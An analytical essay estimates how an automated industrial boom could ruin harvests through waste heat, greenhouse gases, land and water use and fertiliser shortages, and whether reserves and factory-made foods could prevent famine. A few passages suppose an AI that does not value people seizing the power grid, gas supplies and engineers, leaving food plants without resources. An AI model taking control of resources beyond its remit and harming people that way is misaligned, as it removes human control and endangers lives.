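The air now holds about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Doubling that would take about 3,400 billion tonnes if all of it stayed in the air, or 6,700 billion if forests and oceans absorbed half. With yearly doubling, total emissions would reach the first amount after about six doublings and the second after about seven. So carbon dioxide and waste heat would become equally serious at about the same time.

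If industry doubled every year, carbon dioxide and waste heat would become serious problems at about the same time, but only by coincidence. Carbon dioxide builds up over time, while waste heat depends only on current energy use. If industry grew more slowly, carbon dioxide would become a problem first. If industry doubled every month, it would have to double more than nine times before the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled, and waste heat would do serious harm before then.

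Industry is unlikely to run out of coal in time to prevent this. Nachtrieb and Smith list coal resources of 578,000 exajoules, enough to supply today's total energy use for more than 900 years, though much of the coal would be hard to mine.

Small amounts of stronger greenhouse gases could matter too. Forster and colleagues estimate that halogenated gases, which include refrigerants and some gases used in chipmaking, already trap 0.41 watts per square metre. Increasing their concentrations tenfold would add about 3.7 watts per square metre, nearly as much as doubling carbon dioxide.

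Smoke and other fine particles cool the climate instead. They reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, and Forster and colleagues estimate that they now offset about 0.5 °C of warming. Industry that emits them might therefore offset some of the warming it causes, while also reducing the sunlight that reaches crops. Rain washes most particles out of the air within weeks, so if factories cleaned up or shut down, the warming that the particles had offset would start to appear.

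### Farmland and sunlight

Solar farms take up very little land today. Solar power provided 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, or roughly 2,800 terawatt-hours. If solar farms produce an average of 10 watts per square metre of land, generating that much electricity would take about 3 million hectares, compared with about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland worldwide. The actual area is somewhat smaller because many panels are on roofs.

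An industry that ran entirely on solar power would take up much more land at the start. Replacing all 19 terawatts of today's energy supply with solar would take 190 million hectares. But according to the energy think tank Ember, two-thirds of that supply is lost before it does anything useful. Solar electricity avoids much of the loss, so 63 million hectares might be enough.

| Use of land | Area at the start (million hectares) | Doublings to equal a tenth of cropland | Doublings to equal all cropland |
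|---|---|---|---|
| Today's solar farms | 3 | 5.6 | 9 |
| Solar farms for all energy, with little waste | 63 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Solar farms for all energy, with today's waste | 190 | Already larger | 3.1 |
| Mines and factories, if they cover 20 million hectares | 20 | 3 | 6.3 |

The 20 million hectares in the last row is only an illustration. Solar output grew by 30% in 2025. If the area of solar farms kept growing at that rate, it would equal a tenth of cropland after about 15 years and all cropland after about 24.

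Solar panels could be built away from farmland. The Sahara alone covers about 900 million hectares, gets more sun than wheat fields and has few farmers. But all the land on Earth, including Antarctica, is only about nine times as large as its cropland, so building elsewhere would allow at most about three more doublings of solar output. More efficient panels set closer together might produce four times as much power per hectare, which would allow two more doublings, and some panels could float on the sea.

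A solar-powered industry, then, would probably run out of land before its waste heat became ruinous. Losing land would also reduce harvests without the delay expected from warming. A covered field grows nothing from the first day, though neighboring fields may yield as much as before. If industry took average farmland, losing a tenth of it would reduce the harvest by about a tenth.

### Fresh water

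Farms use about 70% of the fresh water that people take from rivers, lakes and wells, or around 2,800 cubic kilometres a year. Factories, power plants and data centres often cool themselves by evaporating water. Removing all the heat from today's energy use this way would evaporate about 245 cubic kilometres a year. If energy use doubled three and a half times, industry would evaporate as much water as farms now take.

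Losing irrigation water would not end farming, since rain waters most of the world's cropland. Industry could also use air or seawater for cooling, or desalinate seawater. Desalination takes roughly 3.5 kWh per cubic metre, so replacing all irrigation water would use about half a percent of the energy of an industry that size. Pumping the water inland would use additional energy. Whether farms ran out of water would depend mostly on whether anyone in charge of industry wanted to keep them going.

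### Fertiliser, fuel and transport

Modern farms depend on manufactured supplies such as fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and losing them could seriously reduce harvests long before industry heated the planet. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, modelled this for the infrastructure-loss scenario, in which electricity grids fail worldwide. In the model, yields fell by 15 to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, and by 35 to 48% once those ran out. Losses reached 75% in some regions but were smaller in most African countries, because farmers there use fewer of these products.

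In an industrial boom, factories could still make fertiliser, but they might earn more from making something else, or an AI might assign the gas and trucks to other work. Much of the damage could result from changes in prices, without anyone deciding to deprive farms of supplies.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in late February 2026 shows how such a shortage begins. FAO's chief economist, Torero Cullen, writes in *The Clock Is Ticking* that tanker traffic through the strait fell by more than 95%. The closure disrupted up to 3 million tonnes of fertiliser trade a month, according to S&P Global's *FAO warns of crop yield losses from delayed fertilizer applications* (2026).

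FreshFruitPortal's *FAO warns of severe global food security risks* (2026) reports that Torero Cullen expected little lasting harm from one month of disruption. If it lasted three months or more, FAO expected lower wheat, rice and maize yields, and more competition for crops from biofuel makers as oil prices rose. By May, FAO was warning of a possible "severe" food price crisis within 6 to 12 months, according to S&P Global's *Strait of Hormuz closure may trigger 'severe' food price crisis* (2026).

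Yet FAO's later forecasts projected rising world cereal stocks. Farming seems to have coped with the first months better than the warnings suggested, but farmers who cut back on fertiliser in 2026 could still see some of the losses in 2027.

A shortage of farm supplies alone would still leave around half the harvest, but other damage could reduce it further. Suppose farms lose 42% of their yield because they lack fertiliser and fuel, 10% of their land, and 16% of output to 3 °C of warming. If each loss applies to what the others leave, the harvest falls to 44% of normal, enough to meet about 64% of the world's rationed need.

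### How much warning people would get

Warning time depends on how much industry still has to grow after the first clear damage. If damage is proportional to the size of industry:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(ruinous size ÷ size at first clear damage)

If the damage becomes clear at a tenth of the ruinous size, industry has 3.3 doublings left, because log₂(10) is 3.3.

| Size at first clear damage, as a share of ruinous size | Doublings left | Doubling every year | Every three months | Every month |
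|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 20 months | 6.6 months |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 10 months | 3.3 months |
| 30% | 1.7 | 21 months | 5 months | 1.7 months |
| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 3 months | 1 month |

Monitoring that detects the damage at 1% of the ruinous size, instead of 10%, would only double the warning time.

Governments may not recognise the problem when warming reaches 10% of 15 °C. That is 1.5 °C, which would cut the harvest by about 8%, and people could easily blame such a loss on bad weather or a war. The planet had already warmed by about 1.3 °C by 2019, and harvests kept growing because farming improved. If governments recognised the problem only at 3 °C, when losses were about 16%, they would have 2.3 doublings left before 15 °C, or 2.3 years with yearly doubling and 10 weeks with monthly doubling.

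Thresholds in crop damage shorten the warning further, since a crop can do fairly well until heat reaches it at flowering and then produce almost nothing. Harvests also give warning infrequently, because most fields produce only one or two crops a year. If industry doubled every month, it could grow from a tenth of the size that would ruin harvests to the full size between sowing and harvest, so there might be no more harvests after the first bad one.

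If industry keeps doubling at the same rate, the ocean's lag doesn't change the warning time much, because it delays the first damage and the final loss by the same amount. Accelerating growth would shorten the warning time. If the first doubling after the damage took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the last, 3.3 doublings would take 2.6 years instead of 3.3 years.

Land losses could come with more warning, because they would start earlier, while growth was still slow. In Binder's model, energy use takes four years to double after full automation and two years to double again. If it followed that path and each later doubling took a year, a solar-powered industry with little waste would take about four years to grow from a tenth of the area of cropland to all of it. A nuclear-powered industry would take about 13 years from full automation to reach the ruinous level of waste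 heat, but most of the damage would come in the last three.

If industry were sited unevenly, some places would get almost no warning and others a good deal. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez et al., 2026) reports that human activity releases a few watts of heat per square metre in suburbs and several hundred in dense city centres. At the city-centre density, a hundred times today's global energy use would fit on about 1% of the Earth's surface.

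Wind would carry much of the heat away from those places. Li and colleagues describe an 1878 calculation that London's heat would warm its air by 1.2 °C an hour, or about 30 °C a day, if none escaped. The actual warming was far smaller. But wind only moves the heat elsewhere on the planet, so concentrating industry would protect distant farms from its buildings and local heat but not from global warming. Farms next to the factories would fail first, which might alert everyone else.

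Governments could get an earlier warning than a bad harvest by measuring the growth of energy use and projecting it forward. If they treated the first doubling after full automation as the warning, they would have about eight doublings left before waste heat became ruinous, instead of the two or three left after a bad harvest. They should count doublings of energy use and land area, because the number of robots could double many times before either changed much.

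### Growth that stops or goes elsewhere

Harvests could survive an industrial explosion if people were in charge and stopped the growth once they were satisfied with their standard of living. If they stopped when everyone lived like a wealthy American, and energy use had risen about tenfold by then, the waste heat would warm the planet by less than 0.3 °C, and efficient solar farms supplying all of that energy would fit inside the Sahara. Fossil fuels would still be dangerous over decades, but governments would have time to replace them.

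Competition between countries is the main reason to doubt that growth would stop there. It makes waste heat especially hard to limit, because a country that builds factories gets all of their output but only part of the warming. Farmland is easier to protect because each country can protect its own.

Industry could also move into space. Nachtrieb and Smith argue that growth beyond the Earth's limits would require collecting sunlight there. Smith works for Blue Origin, a space company, but the physics doesn't depend on who employs Smith. Factories in space would take up no farmland and would release their heat away from Earth. They would protect harvests only if industry moved before its last few doublings on Earth.

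Richards thinks that even nuclear winter or climate change would be unlikely to cause a total loss of agriculture. Industrial growth under human control probably wouldn't cause one either, because people would have to ignore several years of worsening harvests for that to happen. An AI that placed no value on food would have less reason to stop expanding industry. It might still have reason to keep the planet cool, since chips and power plants work less efficiently in the heat, but machines can tolerate temperatures that would kill wheat.

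## Comparing food supply with disruption, month by month

If harvests stopped everywhere at once, the world would run short of food in less than six months. At that point, resilient foods could cover only about 3% of need. If harvests declined evenly over five years and governments started building resilient food production at the first damage to harvests, food would last a little over five years. The United States could probably get through either scenario, though with little margin if a sudden loss came in September.

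These results come from simple arithmetic on published estimates, not from a published model. They are a better guide to which assumptions matter than to exact dates.

### The full test

Reserves have to cover the running total of monthly shortfalls:

starting reserves ≥ sum from month 1 to month T of (need − remaining harvest − new food), for every month T

The test has to hold for every T because food that arrives in year four can't help people who starved in year one, even if supply meets need over ten years as a whole. In some months, harvest and new food may exceed need, but the surplus helps later only if people store it instead of feeding it to livestock.

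### The order in which new foods arrive

Pham and colleagues divide the time after a nuclear winter begins into three periods of 3 to 9 months each, and give sample diets for each one. Adding up the calories in those diets shows how much comes from new foods:

| Period | Main foods | New foods, share of calories |
|---|---|---|
| Living on stocks | Stored grain, potatoes, fish, milk, meat from slaughtered herds | None |
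| Ramp-up, after stocks run low at 3 to 6 months | Potatoes, meat, some grain and soy | 8%, from seaweed or plant-fibre sugar |
| From about a year | Potatoes, relocated wheat and rapeseed, greenhouse crops | 20 to 31%, mostly seaweed and bacterial protein |

After a year, farms still supply at least two-thirds of the calories, so the chronology shows the order in which resilient foods arrive but not that they could replace farming. It also assumes that industry, trade and international cooperation survive. Pham and colleagues leave leaf protein out of the diets because of its cost and availability.

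The diets are short of some vitamins, especially D and E, but none of the deficiencies looks deadly. Timing is the more serious problem, because Throup and colleagues expect "a large discontinuity in production" between when stored food runs out and when new supplies start.

The table below gives one global timetable for the foods, counted from the decision to build. It uses ALLFED's construction times and a single budget of $489 billion a year.

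| Month | Sugar | Seaweed | Leaf and gas protein | All new food, share of need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 9 | 12% | 5% | 0% | 17% |
| 12 | 12% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 18 | 18% | 10% | 3% | 31% |
| 24 | 18% | 10% | 10% | 38% |
| 36 | 18% | 10% | 20% | 48% |
| 60 | 18% | 10% | 31% | 59% |

The sugar comes from converted paper mills and ethanol plants, and stays below the recommended limit of 25% of calories. Seaweed counts only as human food, up to 10%. The conversions use up the budget until about month 8, so protein plants start late. Leaf protein comes first because its published ramp-up is faster, and gas protein then adds about 5.6 percentage points a year.

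### Three speeds of harvest loss

In the worked cases, the world starts with 5.6 months of reserves, and a normal cereal harvest is 145% of rationed need. Animals and fuel makers get only what is left of the harvest after people are fed. Construction starts when the first damage occurs.

The US starts in September with 22 months of food. It spends $179 billion a year on food factories, as much as its manufacturers normally invest in total, and pays Synonym's price for gas protein. Sugar supplies up to 25% of calories.

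| | Harvests lost at once | Lost evenly over one year | Lost evenly over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World: food runs short after | 5.6 months | 15 months | 63 months |
| World: share of need then unmet | 97% | 72% | 39% |
| World: food missing over the next 12 months | 9.5 months' worth | 7.8 months' worth | 4.4 months' worth |
| United States: food runs short after | Does not, but under 4 months of reserves remain at the lowest point | Does not | Does not |

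The slower cases are easy for the US because its harvests are so large. Richards calculates that if Americans learned of a threat in September, began rationing and still brought in the autumn crop, they would have about 100 months of food in December. That implies one harvest provides roughly 80 months of rations. Even half a harvest would feed the country for more than three years, provided none of it went to cattle feed, biofuel or exports.

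In a real industrial explosion, harvest losses would grow over time. If industry doubled every year and damage grew with it, the loss would go from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80% in successive years. The world would run short of food about 47 months after the 10% loss began, with nearly half its need unmet. With monthly doubling, it would run short after 8 to 9 months, not much later than in the sudden case.

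### How much each assumption matters

Estimates of the reserves differ. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, estimate that the reserves in May would last 12 months if no food were wasted, or about 10.5 months with 12% waste. Their total is about twice as large because they estimate what each country holds in that month rather than at the end of its own crop year, and because they include oilseeds, sugar and vegetable oil.

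The results below are for the world, with one assumption changed at a time. The percentage in brackets is the share of need that goes unmet when reserves run out.

| Change | Harvest lost over one year | Harvest lost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months (72%) | 63 months (39%) |
| Reserves of 10.5 months | 22 months (64%) | 77 months (33%) |
| Factory foods arrive 11 months later | 14 months (90%) | 60 months (46%) |
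| Food plants get a quarter of the budget | 14 months (84%) | 51 months (51%) |
| No seaweed or leaf protein | 14 months (82%) | 52 months (47%) |
| Building starts late: after 12 months, or after two years | 13 months (100%) | 47 months (32%) |
| Robots halve building times and the budget quadruples | 19 months (41%) | Does not run short |

In the one-year case, reserves run out before the factories have made much food, so few changes to the factories affect the start of the shortage much. Only larger reserves or much faster construction delay it by more than a few weeks. The factories have a far greater effect on how many people go hungry afterwards.

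In the five-year case, starting late does the most damage. A two-year delay brings the shortage forward by 16 months, more than cutting the construction budget by three-quarters does.

Failing to ration would be worse still. If animals and fuel makers kept their usual share, a harvest that declined over one year would leave the stores empty after 10 months. With a five-year decline, the stores would be empty after three years, and people would start to go short about three months later, two years sooner than with rationing. Avoiding this earlier shortage would require no engineering.

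Of these changes, only the larger reserves would make much difference after a sudden loss. They would feed the world until month 11, when new foods could cover around a fifth of need.

### If factories take as long as the engineers say

The third row of the table adds 11 months to every factory food, to allow for the full year of design and organising in NREL's plan.

The world loses little time from this because it was relying on reserves and the fading harvest anyway. For the US after a sudden loss in September, the delay decides the outcome, together with how much the country is willing to spend:

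| Time to full output of first plants | Spending limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, on ALLFED's method | $179 billion a year | Enough food, with 3.6 months of reserves left |
| 23 months, with a year of design and organising | $179 billion a year | Runs short in month 23; 7 months' worth of food missing in total |
| 22 months, repeat plants | None | Enough food, with nearly 3 months of reserves left |
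| 29 months, first-of-a-kind plants | None | Runs short after 26 months; 2 months' worth missing |

The outcome in the first row is better than comparing gas plants with their cost would suggest. Paying for all the plants takes years, but the early ones, along with sugar, make the reserves last longer while builders work on the rest. In the second row, this extra supply comes too late.

The shortfall in the last row, two months' worth of food, is about 7% of what Americans would eat in those 29 months, so slightly smaller rations from the first day would cover it. That would require someone to know on the first day that the plants would be late.

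### If industry outbids the food plants

Feeding every American on gas protein would take about 16% of US natural gas. According to Richards, the US chemical industry uses 13%, and all manufacturing uses about 30%. Homes, power stations and other users now take the remaining 70%. If manufacturing doubled with the same fuels, it would need 60%, which would bring total demand to 130% of supply, not counting the food plants.

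Gas output would rise too, but probably not fast enough. In Binder's model of a robot economy, machinery doubles within months, while energy takes four to five years to double. Food plants might then buy dryers and chillers easily but struggle to buy gas and electricity, the reverse of the bottlenecks Richards worries about.

High energy prices would hurt poor people most. Making a day's calories of bacterial powder for one person takes 16 to 22 kWh, including the gas the bacteria eat. At 5 cents per kWh, that energy costs about a dollar. If a boom raised energy prices tenfold, it would cost about ten dollars, which most Americans could pay but billions of other people couldn't.

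Data centres could also compete for steel and builders. Companies that expected large profits from new data centres would have little reason to release their welders to build a sugar factory that might earn money only in a famine. Food prices would eventually rise enough for feeding people to pay better than most other work. But prices usually rise after food has become scarce, and work on the factories has to start months or years before that.

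A government could reserve the electricity that food plants needed. Richards notes that the Manhattan Project reportedly used around 14% of US electricity during the Second World War, more than twice what making gas protein for the whole country would take. This assumes that governments still control the power grid. If an AI controlled it and did not have the goal of feeding people, neither prices nor government orders would secure electricity for the plants.

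### If robots build the food plants

Automation could also remove most of the delays in building food factories. Building enough new sugar factories to feed everyone would take about 37 million workers, many of whom would need training, whereas once one robot had learned a skill, the others could copy it. Robot factories could make the centrifuges and dryers. AI engineers could shorten the design work, which hiring more builders can't do.

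Speeding up just one part of Synonym's schedule saves little time. Human emergency crews would mostly speed up construction. Automation could plausibly speed up almost every step, although the work would still have to wait for steel deliveries and for fixes to problems in the first reactors.

In the last row of the table on changed assumptions, robots halve building times and do four times as much work a year. New foods then meet about 40% of the world's need after a year and 70% after two. A five-year decline becomes manageable. A one-year decline still leaves a total shortage of about 4.6 months of food, but the larger reserves that Rivers and colleagues count would be just enough to prevent it.

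If industry grew much larger, making food would take only a small share of its energy. Supplying everyone's calories as gas protein would take roughly 6 to 8 terawatts, about a third of the energy the world now uses. By the time waste heat had ruined most harvests, industry would be using around 500 times as much energy as the world uses today, and feeding everyone would take less than a thousandth of it.

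Gas would be too scarce at that size, but plentiful power would make some foods practical that aren't today. Richards rules out growing crops under lamps because feeding the US this way would take almost seven times the country's electricity, even before cooling the buildings. Feeding the world this way would take about 86 terawatts, which is more than four times all the energy people use now but only 7% of what an industry 64 times larger would have. Factories could also make sugar from carbon dioxide, which needs too much electricity at present. Synthetic fat is closer to being practical, and German soldiers reportedly ate up to 700 kcal a day of "coal butter" during the Second World War.

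The order of events is also encouraging. On Binder's growth path with nuclear power, full automation comes about 13 years before ruinous waste heat, and people would have robots for most of that time. If they controlled the robots, a lack of time to build food production would be unlikely to cause a famine.

The danger is greater early on, while robots are few and energy is scarce. Fertiliser shortages and the loss of farmland could reduce harvests after industry had doubled only a few times, when it was large enough to compete with food factories but not large enough to make food cheap. The danger is also greater if the robots are controlled by an AI that doesn't value people. More factory capacity would then be little reassurance, because the AI might not use it to feed anyone.

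### Designs, pilot plants and extra grain

In Richards's schedules, having built a similar plant before saves about 6 months. Finished drawings and chosen sites could save more time, but neither schedule includes that saving. The 6 months is the difference between the last two rows of the US table.

Against a sudden loss of food supply, stockpiling grain is a better use of money than building food factories in advance. Converting about 850 paper mills would cost around $48 billion and meet 5 to 6% of the world's food need. Having the mills ready on the first day, rather than converting them afterward, would add less than two weeks of food for everyone. The same money would buy about six weeks' worth of grain. Unlike grain, mills keep producing food for years, but builders could still convert them after the disaster, when nobody could buy the grain.

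Changing the rules on biofuel might be cheaper than either. García Martínez and colleagues point out that the corn used for US biofuel in 2022 held enough calories for about 600 million people. Many countries require a fixed amount of biofuel even after a bad harvest. If the requirement lapsed whenever food prices rose sharply, that corn would act as a reserve that no one had to store. But the reserve would be lost if the harvest failed, so it would help in a slow decline and hardly at all in a sudden one.

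Advance warning helps most when it leaves time to bring in a harvest. In Richards's example, three months' notice adds about 30 months to US supplies if it comes in September, but far less if it comes in March, because no corn or soybeans are ready to harvest.

### If the damage reaches pasture and the sea

Losing leaf protein and seaweed brings the five-year shortage forward by 11 months, to month 52, and has a larger effect after that. At month 60, when the harvest is gone, new foods meet about 38% of need instead of 59%. Leaf protein and seaweed, which needed the least machinery, would have supplied the missing fifth of the world's food.

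Farmers might replace some of the lost land. García Martínez and colleagues cite work suggesting that the world's cropland could be doubled in less than a year, since about 10 million square kilometres of forest is young and fairly flat. But industry would compete for flat land too. Clearing the forest might also destroy wood that the sugar mills needed, and the new fields would be no better than the old ones if the weather was too hot for wheat.

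If industry cleared or burned the forests as well, only gas protein and stored food would remain. The US could still pass the test, since its gas plants could eventually supply all its calories. However, people would need a powder with fewer nucleic acids and extra fat. At 5.6 percentage points a year, the world would need about 18 years to build enough plants, and possibly more gas than it now produces.

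### A full model of nuclear winter

Rivers and colleagues have published the most complete comparison of food supply and need. It combines the resilient foods properly and includes the rest of the food system, but nearly all of the team work at ALLFED, so it isn't an independent check on the group's ramp-up times.

The model simulates the ten years after a nuclear war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, month by month. It calculates when to eat each stock of stored food, when to slaughter animals and when to harvest or replant seaweed, so that the worst month has as much food as possible. It does this for each country separately if food trade stops, or for the whole world if trade continues.

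The result is the share of people who could have 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing:

| Measures in place | No food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste; animal feed and biofuel end after 6 to 12 months | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, and people always fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

With no trade and no measures, the share is 15%. Xia and colleagues, whose crop estimates the model uses, found 19% under similar assumptions.

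Without trade, better use of ordinary food raises the share by 36 percentage points, and resilient foods raise it by another 17. Each new food adds only 2 to 6 points on its own. Without rationing, resilient foods add 11 points instead of 17, because more people starve before the factories open. Nigeria, for example, has small stores and a late growing season, so it runs short in the first six months, and seaweed or sugar that arrives afterwards can't change its worst month.

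With trade, resilient foods add 40 points, enough to feed everyone. A country with a long coast can export its surplus seaweed to inland countries, and a country with many paper mills can sell sugar.

Some of the model's assumptions are generous. It assumes that work on seaweed farms starts after 1 month and factory construction after 2, and that the world has already spent $30 million to $300 million on research and pilot plants. Seaweed farms grow by 2,100 square kilometres a day, which would take about 70,000 tonnes of rope a day. The world made about 224 tonnes a day in 2016, so production would have to grow about 300-fold, though Rivers and colleagues think there is enough plastic for it. The model also leaves out fighting, looting and economic collapse, so they regard their percentages as upper limits on the share of people who would survive the famine.

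Rationing, cutting waste and diverting grain from animals would work whatever had damaged the harvest, including an industrial cause. The 40 points from resilient foods depend more on the cause. In the model, cold-tolerant crops provide 17 of those points, or about 350 kcal per person per day, and some of the rest comes from greenhouses that keep plants warm, but neither would help on an overheated planet. Rivers and colleagues also assume that two-thirds of the world's paper mills switch to making sugar. They probably start from the same overestimate of what those mills can make as the earlier sugar study, since they take their growth curves from it.

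Trade could hold up better than after a nuclear war, because ports, banks and governments would still exist. But governments have restricted food exports in far milder crises, including the rice price rises of 2007 and 2008 and the start of the pandemic in 2020. In a network model from *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025), many countries lose 50 to 100% of their food imports if sunlight falls sharply. If harvests declined slowly, governments would have time to agree not to hoard, but they could also see the shortage coming and hoard early.

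### Richards's verdict on the United States

Richards concludes that building enough food factories would take at least 1.5 to 2 years if all went well, and that American food would last 1.5 to 2 years if the disruption began in the worst month, which leaves "little room for error". Most other countries would find it harder.

The verdict is about right for the case it describes, and perhaps slightly pessimistic, since partial output and smaller rations would both help.

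Richards says some countries may already be able to survive almost any agricultural disaster, "as long as modern industry remains intact", and that condition matters more here than any of the dates. In an industrial explosion the factories would be intact, but people would also need to be able to use them. The US could survive such a disaster only if it can spend about half a trillion dollars on food plants and give them a sixth of its gas and many of its process engineers. If an AI had taken those resources, the country would be left with its grain, which would last between two and six years depending on the month, and whatever food people could make without them.

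### Feeding everyone and keeping some people alive

In the sudden case, the world fails the test, but reserves and new foods together could still keep about 42% of the population, or 3.5 billion people, on full rations throughout. This calculation assumes that the other 58% get nothing from the first day. If everyone shared equally instead, the reserves would run out in month 6, and new food would then cover 3% of need.

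In practice the division would mostly follow borders. Richards estimates how long stored crops and animal products would last in the ten most populous countries if none of them traded:

| Country | Months of stored food |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | 21 |
| China | 20 |
| United States | 18 |
| Russia | 9 |
| Mexico | 7 |
| Brazil | 6 |
| India, Pakistan, Bangladesh | 4 each |
| Nigeria | 3 |

These figures are too low because they use each crop's lowest stock of the year, which is why the US has 18 months here instead of 22. The data for most countries are also poor. Still, the figures suggest that three countries, with around two billion people in total, could get through the first year on the food they already hold. They also suggest that South Asia would be in famine before any paper mill had produced sugar.

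Extinction would require every such group to fail, including small ones. Feeding 5,000 people for ten years takes about 11,000 tonnes of grain, roughly 0.001% of the world's cereal stocks. A group with one large grain store, kept dry, could outlast the ramp-up period. The world's monthly shortfall would hardly affect the group, except that hungry people elsewhere would want its grain.

Their problem comes later, if harvests never return. Richards finds that people who had lost mining, manufacturing, transport and power would have far fewer and worse ways to make food. Growing oyster mushrooms on logs is one of the simpler options, but it takes 15 to 25 times as much wood per calorie as making sugar, which rules it out for a country. One person would need about 10 to 16 tonnes of dry wood a year, so 5,000 people would need 50,000 to 80,000 tonnes. A forest could supply that for a long time,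 if the group could protect it from fire and the machines, and if the air stayed cool and damp enough for the mushrooms to grow.
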